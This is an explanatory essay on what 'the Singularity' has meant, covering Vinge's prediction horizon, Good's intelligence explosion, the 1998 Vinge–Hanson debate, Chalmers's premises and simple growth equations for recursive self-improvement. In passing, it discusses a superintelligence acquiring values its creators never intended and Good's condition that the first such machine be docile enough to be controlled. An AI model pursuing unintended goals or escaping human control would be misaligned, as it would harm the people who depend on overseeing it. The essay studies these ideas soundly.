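# What "the Singularity" means: from intelligence explosion and event horizon to the creation of digital minds

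## Where the word came from and the meanings it has carried

The technological Singularity, or "the Singularity", is a hypothetical turning point at which technology, above all artificial intelligence, changes human life so deeply that past experience is no longer a guide. People who use the word roughly agree on that, but they disagree about what the turning point consists of. Some mean the day someone builds a machine smarter than any human. Others mean a chain reaction in which such machines build still better ones, a period of very rapid technical progress, or the limit of what anyone alive today can foresee. The word has also come to mean the arrival of artificial minds as a new kind of being. It was borrowed from mathematics and physics, which caused some of the confusion.

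### Singularities in mathematics and in black holes

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is not well-behaved, for example because it has no value or no single slope there. The usual example is 1/x, which equals 1 at x = 1, 10 at x = 0.1, and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but has no value at x = 0 because division by zero is undefined. A function can also have a singularity where its value is finite. The function |x|, which removes the minus sign from negative numbers, equals 0 at x = 0, but its graph has a sharp corner there and so no single slope.

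Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses a simple equation for the growth of knowledge over time, X′ = gX^φ. Here X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is its growth rate, g is a constant, and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps people to produce more. If φ = 1, growth is exponential, but X is still finite on every date. If φ is greater than 1, X goes to infinity on a definite date.

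Suppose that φ = 2, that X starts at 1 and that g is 0.1 per year. The solution is X = 1/(1 − 0.1t), which is the 1/x curve again, because the denominator shrinks to zero as t approaches ten years. Knowledge doubles after five years, then after another two and a half, then after another one and a quarter, and infinitely many doublings fit inside ten years. The exponential curve with the same start and the same constant reaches only about 2.7 in that time. An exponential, such as the regular doubling of transistors on a chip known as Moore's law, is finite at every point in time, so it contains no mathematical singularity.

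World population once seemed to follow a curve with a mathematical singularity, a point where the value becomes infinite. As IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) recounts, the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two students fitted an equation in 1960 to 24 population estimates covering about 2,000 years. The equation gave an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. It was more accurate than many professional projections for two decades, but real growth began to fall behind it around 1993, and the date has now passed. An infinity in a growth equation means that the equation will stop applying before that date, but it doesn't show what will happen instead.

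Sandberg uses much the same reasoning against critics who dismiss the technological Singularity as physically impossible. Few people, if any, think that progress will become infinite, but a curve that heads for infinity can still describe growth well for a while. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who did most to spread the term, chose it with this in mind. In slides for a conference talk, Vinge (2005) compared the technological Singularity to a mathematical one, a place where some regularity is lost but "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". He also took from physics the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know.

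The physics is that of black holes, which have two features that are easy to mix up, the singularity and the event horizon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), a singularity is a breakdown in spacetime itself. By the most widely accepted definition, spacetime has a singularity if it contains a path that stops after a finite length and cannot be extended. A traveller on such a path would, after a finite time, "run out of world". The event horizon is the boundary around the region from which nothing, including light, can escape. Nothing unusual happens at the horizon, and no local measurement could locate it, because where it lies today depends on what will fall into the black hole later.

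General relativity breaks down at the singularity but still works at the horizon, which only stops outside observers from seeing in. People using the technological metaphor often conflate the two. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints a 1983 passage in which Vinge compared the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" and described it as equally impenetrable. The singularity is at the centre, but the horizon hides it from outside. The choice of image matters because, if the Singularity resembles a horizon, people could pass it without noticing anything special at the time.

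### Ulam's recollection and Vinge's term

The use of the word for human history goes back at least to 1958, when Stanislaw Ulam published a memorial article about his friend John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician and one of the founders of computing, who had died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs in their familiar form could not continue.

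That is one sentence in a long article, and later writers have relied on it heavily. It doesn't mention thinking machines, although von Neumann was working on a theory of automata towards the end of his life and Ulam describes that work in the same article. Ulam quotes von Neumann directly in the sentence before but paraphrases him here, so "singularity" may be either man's word. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a chapter from a futurist book, nevertheless introduces the passage with "Here's what he said". Both men would have known "essential singularity" as a technical term for a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. One of them may have meant the comparison exactly, but a single sentence is too little evidence to tell.

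Vinge (1993) acknowledged the precedent in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay written for a NASA symposium. He quoted Ulam's sentence and remarked that von Neumann "even uses the term", which is a little more than Ulam's paraphrase supports. Vinge thought von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without smarter minds, he thought, people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

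The use of "singularity" for a break in history brought on by technology comes from the conversation between Ulam and von Neumann. Vinge deserves the credit for the phrase "technological singularity" and for tying it to minds greater than ours. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he remembered first saying the phrase on a panel in 1982. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the word itself, and the dictionary's earliest citation is Vinge's piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, but Ulam's article was in print a quarter of a century earlier. As Transpolitica notes, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell had written of "singular points" in human affairs as early as 1873, but he meant moments when a tiny cause, such as a spark in a forest, decides between very different outcomes.

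The main dates fit in a short list:

- 1958: Ulam publishes the recollection of his talk with von Neumann.
- 1965: The statistician I. J. Good predicts an "intelligence explosion" once machines can design better machines.
- 1983: Vinge, in *Omni*, uses "singularity" for what follows the creation of intelligences greater than our own.
- 1993: Vinge's essay forecasts greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030.
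- 2005: The inventor Ray Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near*, which is mainly about accelerating progress.
- 2026: Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk declare that the Singularity has arrived.

Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, points out that Good never used the word "singularity". Other people applied it to his argument later. By 2005, the word referred to at least three different ideas.

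### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky (2007) complained that writers were mashing separate theories into "Singularity paste", and he sorted the theories into three schools of thought. Each school has a fairly modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of the accelerating change school. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up because advances help produce further advances, so people underestimate future change by expecting about as much as they have seen in their own lifetimes. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given technology, including artificial intelligence, will arrive.

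Yudkowsky assigns the event horizon school to Vinge, and the label fits the physics better than Vinge's own image of the black hole's centre. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, so once technology improves on those brains, the future will become different in kind, and much stranger than a world with better gadgets. The strong claim is that nobody can predict such a future at all. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play chess at its level. By the same logic, predicting what a superhuman mind will do requires a mind at least as good.

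The intelligence explosion school comes from Good, and Yudkowsky counts himself in it. It holds that because intelligence produces technology, a technology that improves intelligence creates a loop in which smarter minds find ways to become smarter still. In the strong version of the claim, the loop runs away, or "goes FOOM", like a nuclear chain reaction. This depends on whether each improvement triggers, on average, more or less than one further improvement of similar size. If 100 improvements lead to 90 more, and those to 81, the process dies out after about 1,000 in all. If 100 lead to 110, and those to 121, it keeps growing until it hits some physical limit, and Yudkowsky expects it to far surpass human intelligence before then.

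The core claims support each other. If technology is advancing faster than people intuitively expect, machines or implants that improve on the human brain may come sooner than most people think. Such minds would make the future stranger and speed up the technology that produced them.

A forecaster might extend Moore's law to 2099 to predict what computers will be able to do. This forecast follows naturally from the strong form of accelerating change, but Yudkowsky argues that it contradicts both of the other strong claims. If smarter-than-human AI arrives well before 2099, the forecaster is trying to predict what minds will do when the strong event horizon thesis holds that they are unpredictable. If the strong explosion thesis is right, the curve will be far too low, because the engineers designing the chips will by then think at the speed of transistors rather than neurons. The event horizon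 and explosion theses also conflict with each other, since the claim that intelligence will climb rapidly until it meets physical limits is a prediction about the world after superhuman minds appear.

Yudkowsky added a fourth meaning, which he dreaded and called "Apocalyptism". This is the impression people get third-hand, from a blog post about a newspaper article, that some crazy nerds think something huge is going to happen and that it's basically a religion. It contains no thesis that anyone could argue for or against. He also criticized an older definition from the Extropians, a futurist group, who used "the Singularity" for the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. He objected that this definition comes with no argument, and nothing seems to follow from reaching that point.

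The scheme is better for classifying claims than for classifying people. Danaylov argues that Vinge belongs to the explosion school as much as to the event horizon one, and Vinge's 1993 essay supports this, since it describes an "exponential runaway" and intelligent entities creating still more intelligent ones. Sandberg counted nine meanings in the literature, though his three main groupings are close to Yudkowsky's. The philosopher David Chalmers found the scheme useful, but in *The Singularity* (2010) he treated the intelligence explosion as the core sense of the word. He distinguished it from a loose sense, in which ever faster change has unpredictable consequences, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity.

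One of Sandberg's nine meanings has no school of its own in Yudkowsky's scheme, even though it comes from the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found. The institute defined the Singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". Under this definition, creating such a mind counts as the Singularity even if no intelligence explosion follows and the future stays predictable.

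### The basic vocabulary and five definitions

A few terms come up in nearly every version. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks. Superintelligence goes far beyond that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 1997 as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", a definition Danaylov quotes. Chalmers defines it as a system at least as far above the smartest human as that human is above a mouse. He uses a separate term, AI+, for any system that is merely smarter than the smartest human. The gap between the two is large enough that a person could expect AI+ soon and doubt that superintelligence will ever arrive.

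Recursive self-improvement might close that gap. In this process, an AI system improves the design of its successors, which then improve the design of theirs. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI, and writers call it slow or fast, or soft or hard, depending on how long it lasts. In Vinge's 2005 slides, a soft takeoff lasts years, and people may never agree on when it began or ended, while a hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours.

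With these terms in hand, five definitions cover most of what people have meant:

- On the horizon definition, the Singularity is the point beyond which humans cannot predict or understand events, because smarter minds drive them.
- On the explosion definition, it is a runaway process in which intelligence improves itself, each gain speeding the next.
- On the acceleration definition, it is the steep stretch of a long, smooth curve of technical progress.
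- On the superhuman-mind definition, it is the event of creating a greater-than-human intelligence, whatever follows and however fast.
- On the digital-minds definition, it is the arrival of artificial minds as a new kind of being, perhaps with experiences and interests of their own.

The horizon, explosion and acceleration definitions correspond to Yudkowsky's schools, and the superhuman-mind definition is the Singularity Institute's. Writers easily switch between them. Transpolitica first equates the Singularity with the creation of AGI, which only has to match people, but a few lines later says the trigger is AIs that are "comprehensively more intelligent than humans".

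The digital-minds definition differs most from the others because it concerns the nature of the new minds rather than their abilities. In the research literature, a digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience, though some authors use the phrase for any mind-like AI. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence explicitly leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious. A machine could therefore be smarter than every living person without feeling anything, and a program only as smart as a dog could conceivably feel a good deal.

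Transpolitica considers and rejects a related definition, on which the Singularity comes when an AI "becomes self-aware". It argues that the term conflates a system's ability to inspect and redesign its own code with its having conscious thoughts or feelings. The ability to redesign itself could speed up progress in AI, but Transpolitica sees no place for consciousness in the definition because it thinks the dangers and opportunities come from greater intelligence, with or without feelings. This is reasonable if the only question is what AI will do to humans, but it leaves out whatever might matter to the machines.

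## The Singularity as a limit on prediction

The horizon definition began as a problem in writing fiction. In the 1960s Vinge published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with artificially enhanced intelligence, and proposed a sequel about a human given the same enhancement. John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, rejected the proposal, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story. A writer can invent the thoughts of a clever chimpanzee because people are still cleverer, but it is much harder to invent the thoughts of someone far cleverer than the writer.

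### The *Omni* column and the NASA paper

Vinge turned this problem into a claim about history in a short column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, which he calls a "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the passage quoted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world will then "pass far beyond our understanding". He thought this already troubled some science-fiction writers, because it ruled out realistic stories about an interstellar future. A story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible. In a 2001 interview that the dictionary also quotes, Vinge said the reason was that the creative impetus would no longer come from us.

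The 1993 NASA paper gives a fuller argument, in which Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and smarter than people. A large computer network might wake up, together with its users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman themselves. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Vinge was more confident that one route would work because there were several. He thought that amplifying human intelligence would probably be much easier than building AI from nothing, since human brains have already solved the hardest problems.

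Vinge gave dates for his forecast because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for the past thirty years. Vinge said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he acknowledged that comparing computers with brains was uncertain. At a workshop in August 1992, a minority of participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power, while most accepted an estimate that machines would catch up in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, which could leave computers short of the brain's power by a factor of ten billion. If that was right, Vinge wrote, the Singularity might never happen, and hardware would stop improving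 in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work.

Vinge compared humans with animals to explain what would follow if it did happen. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each option in the world. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such experiments at much higher speeds would open a gap as large as the one between humans and the lower animals. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably arrive within a century. He therefore called the event a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

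He also wrote that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". The wall resembles a black hole's event horizon, because the future might be hidden from us if someone smarter is making the decisions. The discarded models are a different idea, closer to the singularity behind the horizon, where our concepts might no longer apply. The Long Now Foundation quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as saying that at this singularity "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down".

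Vinge supports the second possibility by distinguishing weak from strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-level mind that runs very fast, so a person with enough time could follow its thoughts. A strongly superhuman mind differs from a human one in kind. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever arrive at a human insight, and he clearly expected that it would not. Strongly superhuman minds might copy and merge parts of themselves, exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit a problem. Much of what people believe about persons, including a good deal of ethics, assumes that minds are separate, stay more or less the same, and communicate slowly. Vinge thought the new era would be too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil.

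By 1995 Vinge was describing the limit on prediction in absolute terms. He told Kevin Kelly in *Singular Visionary*, a Wired interview excerpted by Elon University, that machines as smart as humans would soon lead to smarter ones, and that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

### The argument, and a game of chess

Vinge never set the case out as a formal argument, but with the premise behind Yudkowsky's Deep Blue example it goes like this:

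1. To predict what an agent will choose, you must be at least as smart as the agent.
2. Once minds smarter than any human exist, their choices will shape the future.
3. So no human can predict that future.

The Deep Blue example supports the first premise, because anyone who could foresee all of a chess engine's moves could play as well as the engine. The same reasoning applies beyond chess. For example, if you could predict every design a superhuman engineer would produce, you could produce those designs yourself.

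A club player facing a top chess engine can't predict its moves but can predict, with near certainty, that it will win. Under the Elo system, which chess organizations use to rate players, someone rated D points below their opponent has an expected score per game of 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)), where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. When D is 0, the expected score is half a point, and nobody can say who will win. When D is 400, it is about one point in eleven games. When D is 2,000, a plausible gap between a club player and a top engine, it is about one point in 100,000 games. The formula is only a rough guide at such extremes, but the weaker player does get better at predicting the result as the gap widens, even while getting worse at predicting the engine's moves.

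The first premise is therefore true only of an agent's detailed choices, not their outcome, and even some of those choices are predictable. If the engine has only one legal move, a beginner can name it, and any decent player can expect the engine not to give away its queen for nothing.

The chess example does not refute Vinge, because the player knows what the engine is trying to do, and nobody knows that about a future superintelligence. If the engine's programmers had secretly set it to lose, to prolong the game as much as possible, or to get both knights into the corners, the player could still expect it to succeed but would no longer know what its goal was. The player also knows from the rules of chess exactly what the engine can and cannot do, whereas a superintelligence might find options that no human has thought of. The example suggests that the post-Singularity world is unpredictable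 mainly to the extent that we don't know what the new minds will want, and only secondarily because they will be smart.

### The dispute of 1998

Critics challenged Vinge on this point in 1998. The economist Robin Hanson was frustrated that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. He recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, including I. J. Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson. Thirteen sent comments, Vinge replied to them, and an open debate ran on the Extropians' email list from 6 to 20 September. Vinge noted that people had mostly doubted in the past that anyone could build a human-level machine, but this group mostly doubted that superhumans would be unknowable.

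Bostrom, one of the thirteen, distinguished unpredictability from the arrival of superintelligence and from very rapid progress, and thought it unfortunate that some people had included unpredictability in the definition of the Singularity. He wrote that this tended to create "a mental block". He pointed out that it is a strong claim, because it means that people know little about the world after the Singularity and also that they cannot find out. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because they could not predict the effects of anything they did now.

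The claim that the future is unknowable can be both discouraging and true, but it creates a problem for anyone who makes it and also wants people to prepare. Vinge did both. His 1993 paper is subtitled *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, and in it he wrote that people have the freedom to set the initial conditions, as they might with an avalanche, although he admitted that it may not be clear which nudge is the right one. If some nudges are better than others and people can have any idea which, then they know something about what comes after the Singularity.

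Bostrom also expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were many competing agents, he expected economic reasoning to explain some of their behaviour. Because people would create the first superintelligence, he thought they could influence its values, and it would then use its great power to realize them. The future might therefore have a fairly small number of "tracks", one for each set of values the creators might plausibly have, and each would lead to a world with as much as possible of whatever the superintelligence valued. A person might be able to predict a good deal about such a world without having any idea what it would be like to live in it.

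This applies the chess player's reasoning to history by identifying the goal, assuming competence, and predicting success. It has the same weakness, because it depends on identifying the goal correctly. Bostrom granted that a superintelligence could end up with values nobody intended, but he treated this as a serious mistake that might not happen. If that mistake is easy to make, knowing what the creators want doesn't tell you which outcome to expect.

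An earlier exchange on the same list had ended similarly. In July 1998 Hanson offered one of his papers as a mathematical prediction about behaviour after the Singularity, and argued that knowing nothing about a subject today is no reason to give up studying it. Clemmensen (1998) replied that the paper was well reasoned but started from unsupported assumptions about how a superintelligence would be built and what would motivate it.

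Some predictions avoid this objection because they hold whatever the new minds want. The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the thirteen, pointed out that a prediction usually needs only to be probable, not certain. Nobody knew for certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in the 1996 election, but it was reasonable to think it very likely. Nielsen argued that physics and computer science already rule some things out. If special relativity is right, faster-than-light signals would allow messages into the past, so it's very likely that no mind will ever send such a signal. Quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies unknown quantum states. Researchers have also proved that certain computational problems have no efficient solution, even on a quantum computer. Vinge accepted these as good examples of goals that even superhumans could not reach. Nielsen conceded that they don't help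 much in predicting politics or everyday life.

Others disputed the comparison with animals. Vinge's supporters liked to say that humans would understand posthumans about as well as insects or goldfish understand humans. In the open debate, the programmer Hal Finney argued that insects can't grasp human society, but their simple models of the world work for the few things that matter to them (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). A butterfly's built-in model treats large animals as possible threats, so it flees from people, which is useful because some of them are trying to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have long thrived alongside humans. Finney concluded that people might be like ants to posthumans and still correctly predict some of what posthumans do.

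The reply is clever but less reassuring than it looks. Insects cope with humans through instincts that evolved over millions of generations of trial and error, in which the individuals with bad models died. People trying to foresee the first superhuman minds have had no such trials, and presumably want to avoid learning through fatal mistakes.

Hanson had a better objection to the goldfish comparison. He denied that minds form a single scale on which each one is incomprehensible to those well below it. A goldfish fails to understand people because it seems incapable of any abstract thought. Humans have general language and reasoning, and they have built sciences of mind and computation that apply to many possible minds, including some far more capable than ours. A group of people can also understand systems that are too complex for any one member. Hanson thought our vision of the future "fades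 into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than stopping at a sharp horizon.

Vinge expected the new minds to bring much faster progress because they would run simulations faster. Hanson also objected to this on economic grounds, arguing that smarter or quicker workers lower the cost of some kinds of production, which gives the economy a one-time jump but not a permanently higher growth rate. Computers had been making engineers more capable for decades, yet Moore's law had not sped up, because their design problems had become harder too. In a post on 7 September, Hanson added that progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on the overall rate of progress.

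Finney replied that computers might simply have been too weak to make much difference so far. If their total power continued to grow, it would overtake that of all human brains within a few decades and could then become millions of times greater. Hanson answered that even on this assumption the economy might double about every two years, which he doubted was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. The speed matters for prediction because forecasters need time to correct their mistakes. Even if the economy doubled every two years, people could revise their expectations along the way, but in a transition that took a few days they would have to rely on what they had worked out beforehand.

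Sandberg complained that many discussions of the Singularity stop at the statement that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards, just as some religious believers end an inquiry with "It is the Will of God". He was criticizing the version of the idea in which people are transformed into something wholly unknowable, and he listed the prediction horizon as a separate version. Hanson borrowed the comparison to criticize Vinge's word "unknowable". He complained that many of Vinge's fans scolded anyone who tried to analyse the world after the Singularity, and he asked Vinge to scold those fans.

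### What Vinge gave up

Vinge gave up quite a lot. In a message that Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September, he reduced his view to two points: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would produce forms of progress "that are qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". In his reply to the commentators, he also denied that "singularity" implied anything infinite, as he would again in 2005, and said that the suggestion of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness.

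He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's claim that any mind with human-level understanding could understand higher minds in general terms. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he increasingly found a more level-headed view plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person. It would preside over a vast amount of unconscious processing, much as human consciousness does, and would seem like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. Such a mind might find solutions that nobody else could while wanting things that people can understand, much as a chess player can know that an engine is playing for checkmate without being able to find its moves.

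Vinge did not defend the fans either. He said that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that if the transition were slow, such speculation would be a matter of life and death. In saying this, he came close to conceding Bostrom's point about steering.

Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and said that the real disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants a billion years from now may be very hard to imagine, but Vinge thought the same degree of change was likely within a few years of the first superhuman AI. After Vinge's reply, Hanson gave up the discussion with the words "O.K. Uncle", and said that, as far as he could tell, Vinge's concept amounted to saying that big changes will come when superhumans do.

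The weaker claim still has some content, because there are two reasons to expect forecasts to do worse than they did in earlier technological revolutions. When people failed to foresee what the printing press or the steam engine would do, other people had invented those machines and could explain them, and ordinary human motives drove their use. If superhuman minds do the inventing, perhaps nobody with a human mind will understand the invention at the time, and the motives may be unfamiliar as well.

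People can know some things about the future after the Singularity. Physical limits will still hold, and a mind that is far more capable than its rivals will probably get its way where their aims conflict. People cannot predict how it will do so, and they cannot say much about the result without knowing its aims. Whether humans would flourish or die out depends on those aims more than on almost anything else, so the question people care about most is also among the hardest to answer before the Singularity. The difficulty is in learning an unfamiliar agent's goals, and people can work on that problem, especially if they are the ones building the agent.

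The strong wording remained in use after the concession. At least two years after the debate, Vinge told the magazine Strange Horizons that the world after the Singularity is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side". The SF Encyclopedia still defines the Singularity as the point where technology accelerates "off the map" into unpredictable regions.

Even in its weaker form, the definition depends on the observer. During the 1998 debate, Michael Lorrey argued that the Singularity would always stay in the future, because as people became smarter, the limit of what they could understand would move further ahead. He thought the internet culture of 1998 was already beyond the Singularity for some people living without modern technology. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would more properly regard the Singularity as a horizon. He kept the word "Singularity" because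 "horizon" suggests that the same traveller arrives on the far side, which he doubted. The child that an embryo grows into contains, in a sense, everything the embryo was, but it would be odd to say that the embryo had merely travelled past its horizon.

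## The Singularity as an intelligence explosion

The explosion definition describes a process of self-improvement, whereas the horizon definition is about what people can know. This process could happen whether or not anyone had foreseen the result. The best-known argument for an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing.

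### Good's argument

"The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", wrote Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Much of that long paper deals with how brains and machines might store meaning, but the argument people remember takes only a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
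2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Chalmers quotes the passage but stops just before this condition.

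In setting out the argument, Good uses "intelligence explosion" twice and never "singularity". The second time, he is criticizing B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good thought this overlooked the explosion. He wrote that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary intelligence, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

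Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea back before 1965, to a 1959 paper by Good and a 1951 lecture in which Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". People later began calling the idea the "Singularity", partly because Vinge quoted Good's 1965 passage in his 1993 NASA paper.

There is a gap between the third step and the fourth. A machine that is better than people at design can build something better than people can, but an explosion requires it to build something better than itself. Chalmers closes the gap by pointing out that people built the first such machine. If it can improve on the best machine people can build, it can improve on itself, and its successor can do the same.

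The argument does not establish how much better each new machine would be than the last. The improvements might get smaller until the process stopped. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong, because his premises allow for the process to stop in this way.

### Yudkowsky's series

Good's argument also leaves open how long the process would take. In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a mechanism that would make it very quick, and Yudkowsky gave a short version in the 1996 essay *Staring Into the Singularity*. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and the researchers who design them are programs running on those computers. After one doubling, the researchers do two years of work in one calendar year, so the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4, infinitely many doublings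 fit into four years.

Yudkowsky (1996) posted this to the Extropians' email list on 16 November, remarking "Mathematically, I believe it's called a 'singularity'", and announced the essay there two days later. The word has its strict mathematical sense here, because computing power would become infinite on a definite date.

The series is about speed, and a mind can become faster without becoming smarter. Chalmers therefore separates a "speed explosion" from an intelligence explosion and notes that either could happen without the other. They would also work well together. If a machine needs two years of its own time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and this continues forever, both speed and intelligence become infinite within four calendar years.

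Hanson had already objected on the list that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky answered that recursive Moore's law would outpace any growth in a task's difficulty. But this assumes that every doubling takes two years of the researchers' own time, which is what Hanson doubted. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, researchers who are twice as fast still need two calendar years for it. Progress slows down if the work more than doubles and speeds up only if it less than doubles. Most of the later argument about the intelligence explosion is about whether the work grows slowly enough for progress to speed up.

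By September 1998 Yudkowsky was calling the series an illustration of positive feedback rather than a technical argument, and wrote that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. But he thought the series was too pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and gains in intelligence itself. He expected the Singularity between one hour and one year after the first AI with superhuman scientific abilities.

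### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers put the case in a form that makes it easier to see what a critic has to deny. The 2010 paper has three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human before long.
2. If there is, AI+ will follow soon after, meaning a system more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI+, superintelligence will follow soon after.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he is defending a much slower timeline than Yudkowsky's four years. Each premise also holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

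Chalmers argues that human-level AI is achievable because the brain is a machine, which engineers should eventually be able to simulate. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people with foresight ought to manage it faster. The step to AI+ depends on how the first human-level AI is made. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents cannot improve the process to have cleverer children. Brain simulation has the same drawback, because improving it only makes the copy more accurate. Machine learning avoids this drawback, since engineers can improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer.

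The step from AI+ to superintelligence is Good's explosion, and it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. Chalmers gives an example of how the thesis might fail, in which the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The total gain then never exceeds about 21%.

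Chalmers thought the thesis plausible, and that a 10% gain would more likely lead to a gain of well over 10% in the next generation. As evidence, he said that Turing's design ability was not very different from an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance.

The argument requires only that some ability, such as programming, improves the ability to build systems that have more of it, and that other abilities people care about rise along with it. It does not need a single quantity called intelligence. The explosion could therefore be lopsided, with programming ability rising sharply while wisdom barely changes. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of motivation, because people or the machines themselves might decide not to build the next generation.

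### The growth equation

A simple equation shows how much depends on the returns to intelligence:

dI/dt = k·I^p

Here I is the level of intelligence, dI/dt is how fast it is rising, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and p measures the returns. Sandberg discusses the same equation for knowledge instead of intelligence. When p is 1, a system that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast. When p is 2, it improves four times as fast, and when p is 0.5, only about 1.4 times as fast.

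Suppose I starts at 1, k is 0.5 per year, and t is the time in years. The solution is I = (1 + 0.25t)² for p = 0.5, I = e^(0.5t) for p = 1, and I = 1/(1 − 0.5t) for p = 2.

| Returns p | Intelligence after two years | Time to reach 100 | Length of each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 36 years | 41% longer than the last |
| 1 | 2.72 | 9.2 years | the same as the last |
| 2 | infinite | 1.98 years | half as long as the last |

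The curve has a mathematical singularity only if p is above 1, in which case it reaches infinity after 1/((p − 1)k) years. At p = 1.1 this takes 20 years, and for much of that time the curve is hard to distinguish from an ordinary exponential.

Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the curve for p = 2 must eventually level off. Suppose that physics sets a ceiling of 1,000 and that growth slows in proportion as intelligence approaches it, so the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by (1 − I/1000). Intelligence then reaches 10 after about 1.8 years and 900 after about 2.02 years, so it still rises ninetyfold in eleven weeks. With a ceiling of 3, the growth would hardly count as an explosion. An explosion therefore depends on how far the physical limits lie above human intelligence, and Chalmers sees little reason to think that human brains are near them.

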